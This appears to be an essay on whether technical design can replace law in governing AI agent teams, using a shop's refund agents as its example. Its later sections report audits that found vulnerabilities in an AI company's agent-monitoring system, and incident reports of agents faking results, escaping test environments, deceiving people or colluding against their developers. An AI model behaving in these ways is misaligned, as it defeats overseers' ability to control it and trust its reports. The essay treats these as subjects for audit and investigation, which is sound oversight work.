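In the essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig explains that the internet's basic protocols move data without identifying who sent it or what it contains. This protects free speech but also makes illegal material hard to control. Neither effect is permanent, because companies can add software that identifies people. That software could let people prove they are adults without revealing anything else, or it could reveal everything on their certificate. Lessig expected programmers to protect privacy only if the market or the law gave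 them a reason to.

The shop will face the same choice with customers' agents. A credential could prove only that an agent may claim a refund on one order, or it could also reveal the customer's name, address and purchase history. Either would let the shop identify the agent.

Lessig's essay argues for more public control over code, though it is sometimes read as saying that code can replace law. Lessig argued that private interests choose the rules when government does not: "When government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place." One example was RealJukebox, a music program that secretly sent its maker data about its users. Lessig thought a technical standard might help, but that law would work well here, for instance by treating the taking of such data without permission as theft. Lessig also thought it proper to let the market develop first, which is roughly what governments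 have done with agent teams since 2023.

### Preventing conduct or judging it

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, British legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2019) asks what people lose when technology leaves them no choice. He starts with a drone that closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018. The government responded by extending the no-fly zone around airports to three miles. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there.

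Brownsword places such technology on a scale from soft to hard. A car that warns its driver about speeding or reports the driver to a central register is at the soft end, because the driver can still speed. A car that cannot exceed the limit is at the hard end, which Brownsword calls technological management. This corresponds to what the designers of electronic institutions called regimentation, though they were concerned with software rather than people.

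In *Code, control, and choice*, Brownsword (2005) defined code as any way of steering conduct that bypasses practical reason, meaning a person's own judgement about what to do. A court relies on that judgement, so it can ask why a driver was speeding and take account of a dying passenger, while a speed limiter treats every driver alike. Brownsword also uses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's thought experiment about an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens almost never do wrong. These citizens can't explain why their actions are good, so in Brownsword's view they are no longer moral agents. In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, Brownsword (2006) considers mixing rules with technology, and asks how far a community could go before its citizens stopped doing the right thing for the right reason.

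People may also refuse a hard limit that would protect them. In 1974 the US Congress rejected a device that would have stopped cars from starting until the occupants fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the device would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries.

This objection has little force against limits on agents, because a permission that stops the engineer agent from paying refunds takes no moral choice away from a person. It has more force when the same software limits people. A customer who missed the returns deadline because of an operation may deserve an exception but can't ask for one through a menu of six reasons. The shop can therefore be strict with its agents, but it should let customers reach a staff member who can overrule the software.

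People may also not realize that someone chose a hard limit. Drivers know a speed bump is there on purpose, but a customer looking at the menu can't tell whether the shop deliberately left out a seventh reason or an agent never thought of it.

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, agree with Brownsword that a rule guides people only if they could disobey it. They expect the balance between several ways of controlling behaviour to shift, but they don't expect code to replace law. They also note that modern states have rules about making rules. A legislature has to fit a new law into existing law, and people can challenge the new law in court. Nothing similar governs the shop when it sets a refund ceiling, unless a law gives customers a way to challenge it.

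### A law that requires design

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines technical design with outside rules. Article 25 requires any organisation that decides how and why to process personal data to build data protection into its systems, from the planning stage until the processing ends. By default, the organisation may process only the data it needs for each purpose. It must consider the state of the art, the cost, and the risks to people, but the article does not prescribe an architecture.

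For the refund team, this could mean giving the engineer agent a failure log with order numbers but no names. Replacing the free-text box with a menu would also help, since customers could no longer type in details of their health. The shop chooses how to meet its legal duty under Article 25, but a regulator can later find the design inadequate, order changes and impose a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under a separate article, people harmed by a breach can claim compensation.

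In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million for breaching Article 25, after outsiders used Facebook's search and contact features to collect details of up to 533 million users. The fine shows that authorities can punish bad design, but it came years after the data had leaked, and we can infer little from it about how many other companies improved their systems.

There are reasons to expect modest results. Brownsword cites the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who predicted that building privacy into systems would struggle to catch on, even with explicit legal backing, because it conflicts with powerful business and state interests and matters little to most consumers and engineers. The duty under Article 25 also falls on the organisation that uses the data. The regulation only encourages software makers to help, so the maker of a multi-agent framework has no duty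 under that article unless it handles personal data itself.

### Five questions for any proposed substitute

Article 25 works as law because it answers questions that a design constraint often leaves open. Anyone who offers a constraint in place of a rule should be able to answer five:

1. Does it bind an agent that makes mistakes or tries to get past it?
2. Who can remove it, and would anyone outside find out?
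3. Can an outsider verify it without taking the builder's word?
4. Does it cover effects across organisations?
5. Who provides a remedy when it fails?

The table applies them to five common constraints. None of the constraints provides compensation, so the last column shows what each contributes to a claim against the shop.

| Constraint | Does it bind? | Who can remove it? | Can an outsider verify it? | Does it cover other organisations? | What it adds to a remedy |
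|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Weakly, unless separate credentials back them | The developer | Yes, with access to the prompts and credentials | No | Points to the person who answers for the agent |
| Structured handoffs | Against missing values, but often not wrong ones | The developer who maintains the form | Yes, by submitting faulty forms | Only if both sides use the format | Shows where a wrong value entered |
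| Message logs | No, they only record | Whoever runs the log | Only if neither agents nor staff can alter it | Only the company's own side | Supplies evidence |
| Permissions | Yes, within their scope | The account's administrator | Yes, by attempting a forbidden action | Yes, if the other organisation enforces them | Limits the loss |
| Human approval | Only if the software waits and the reviewer has time | A manager | Partly, from review times and planted errors | Only if the reviewer can see both sides | Gives investigators a named person to question |

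A permission that another organisation enforces comes closest to replacing a rule. Suppose the payment company refuses to pay out more than $5,000 a day in refunds for the shop, and its contract with the shop requires both to agree to any change. The agents can't raise the cap, the shop can't raise it alone, and an auditor can test it by requesting $5,001 in refunds. A law limiting the shop's daily losses would then add very little.

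The cap can replace a rule about the size of losses, but it doesn't check whether the money goes to the right people. On a busy day it would also delay refunds the shop owes, so those customers would still need a law that sets a deadline.

The answers also show what kind of outside rule is missing. If the builder can quietly remove a good constraint, a legal duty to keep it would help. If outsiders can't verify it, they need a right to inspect. If effects cross organisations, an authority needs jurisdiction over all of them. If there is no remedy for harm, liability rules or insurance are needed. If a constraint doesn't restrict the agents' behaviour, it needs better engineering first, since a legal duty to keep it would only preserve a weak instruction.

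### Voluntary, recognised or compulsory design

The lightest arrangement leaves design to the builder. It costs the state almost nothing, lets builders experiment, and suits choices that affect only the builder, such as whether the architect agent writes its design in a form or in free text. But it would do little for the four customers whose refunds never arrived.

Under another arrangement, the law sets the duty and accepts good design as evidence that a company has met it. The AI Act does this for companies that follow a harmonised standard, and the GDPR lets an organisation use an approved certification as part of its proof under Article 25. This gives the company some certainty about compliance while leaving it some freedom in how to comply. The danger is that the company adds features without showing that they work. The shop could present a complete record of approvals by reviewers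 who spent 30 seconds on each payment change. A regulator can guard against this by asking how many planted errors those reviewers caught.

A legislature can also require a particular design. An inspector can easily check whether a required log exists, and a small company knows what to install. But the law may lock in today's architecture. If a law had required MetaGPT's sequence of documents, builders could not have switched entirely to the adaptive task graphs that later outperformed it. The usual solution is to require a result instead, for example that a named person must be able to stop every agent within a minute, and leave the method open. A small company may then not know what it must do to comply. Guidance that a regulator can revise each year would help, as long as the regulator has staff who understand the systems.

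Compulsory design could also burden open-source developers. People who publish a framework for free often don't know who uses it or what for, and it earns them no money to pay for assessments. Some might stop publishing, which would leave shops more dependent on a few large vendors. The law could instead put the duties on the company that deploys the framework or sells a product built with it, as the AI Act largely does. The shop then has to test and document code that it didn't write. Companies that use the same framework could share the cost of those tests, but each would still have to test its own combination of agents, tools and permissions.

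### Audits by outsiders

An audit lets someone other than the builder check the answers. Its value depends on finding things that insiders have missed, and some evidence suggests it can. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and in October 2026 they reported finding several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise on some of Anthropic's systems found several in March. Both companies have strong security teams and good reason to look for such flaws themselves.

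Two people working for three weeks is about 30 person-days. A large AI company can easily support that, but a shop with a refund service probably can't, so compulsory audits would have to depend on the possible harm. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months to fund this and other work, which gives some idea of what specialist auditing costs.

The other limit is that testers need the company's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers access, but a company that expected bad results could refuse. The audits that six companies agreed to under the White House accord also depend on the companies' consent. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may hesitate to fail it. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving auditors, setting the scope of their work and receiving their reports directly.

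### Independent investigation of incidents

An investigation can start from a known failure and pursue any lead, whereas an audit samples a system before anyone knows what will go wrong. METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, 2026, about a month before its report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which AI companies would log every incident where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review deeper investigations of the worst ones.

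Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the company's planned fix would address it. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they might remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

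There would be many incidents to investigate. METR's May 2026 report on agents inside four large AI companies documented 44, including faked results and escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they gave less attention to the warning signs of May and June. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR was also not paid for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Both facts support METR's independence, but it was still working there at OpenAI's invitation.

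Aviation offers a stronger model. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, whether or not the airline agrees. A similar body for AI would need scarce, expensive experts, and it would hold company secrets and possibly instructions for serious attacks. Companies might also record less if they expected investigators to pass everything to claimants' lawyers. US aviation law partly addresses this by barring the board's reports from lawsuits for damages, though claimants can still use the underlying facts. An AI investigator could work under the same rule. A legislature could also limit its cases to serious harm, leaving a double refund at one shop to the shop and its customers.

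Legal powers would matter most when several companies hold the evidence. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, while OpenAI held the agents' transcripts and training data. An investigator needs both companies' records to understand what the agents did and why, and neither company can order the other to hand over its records.
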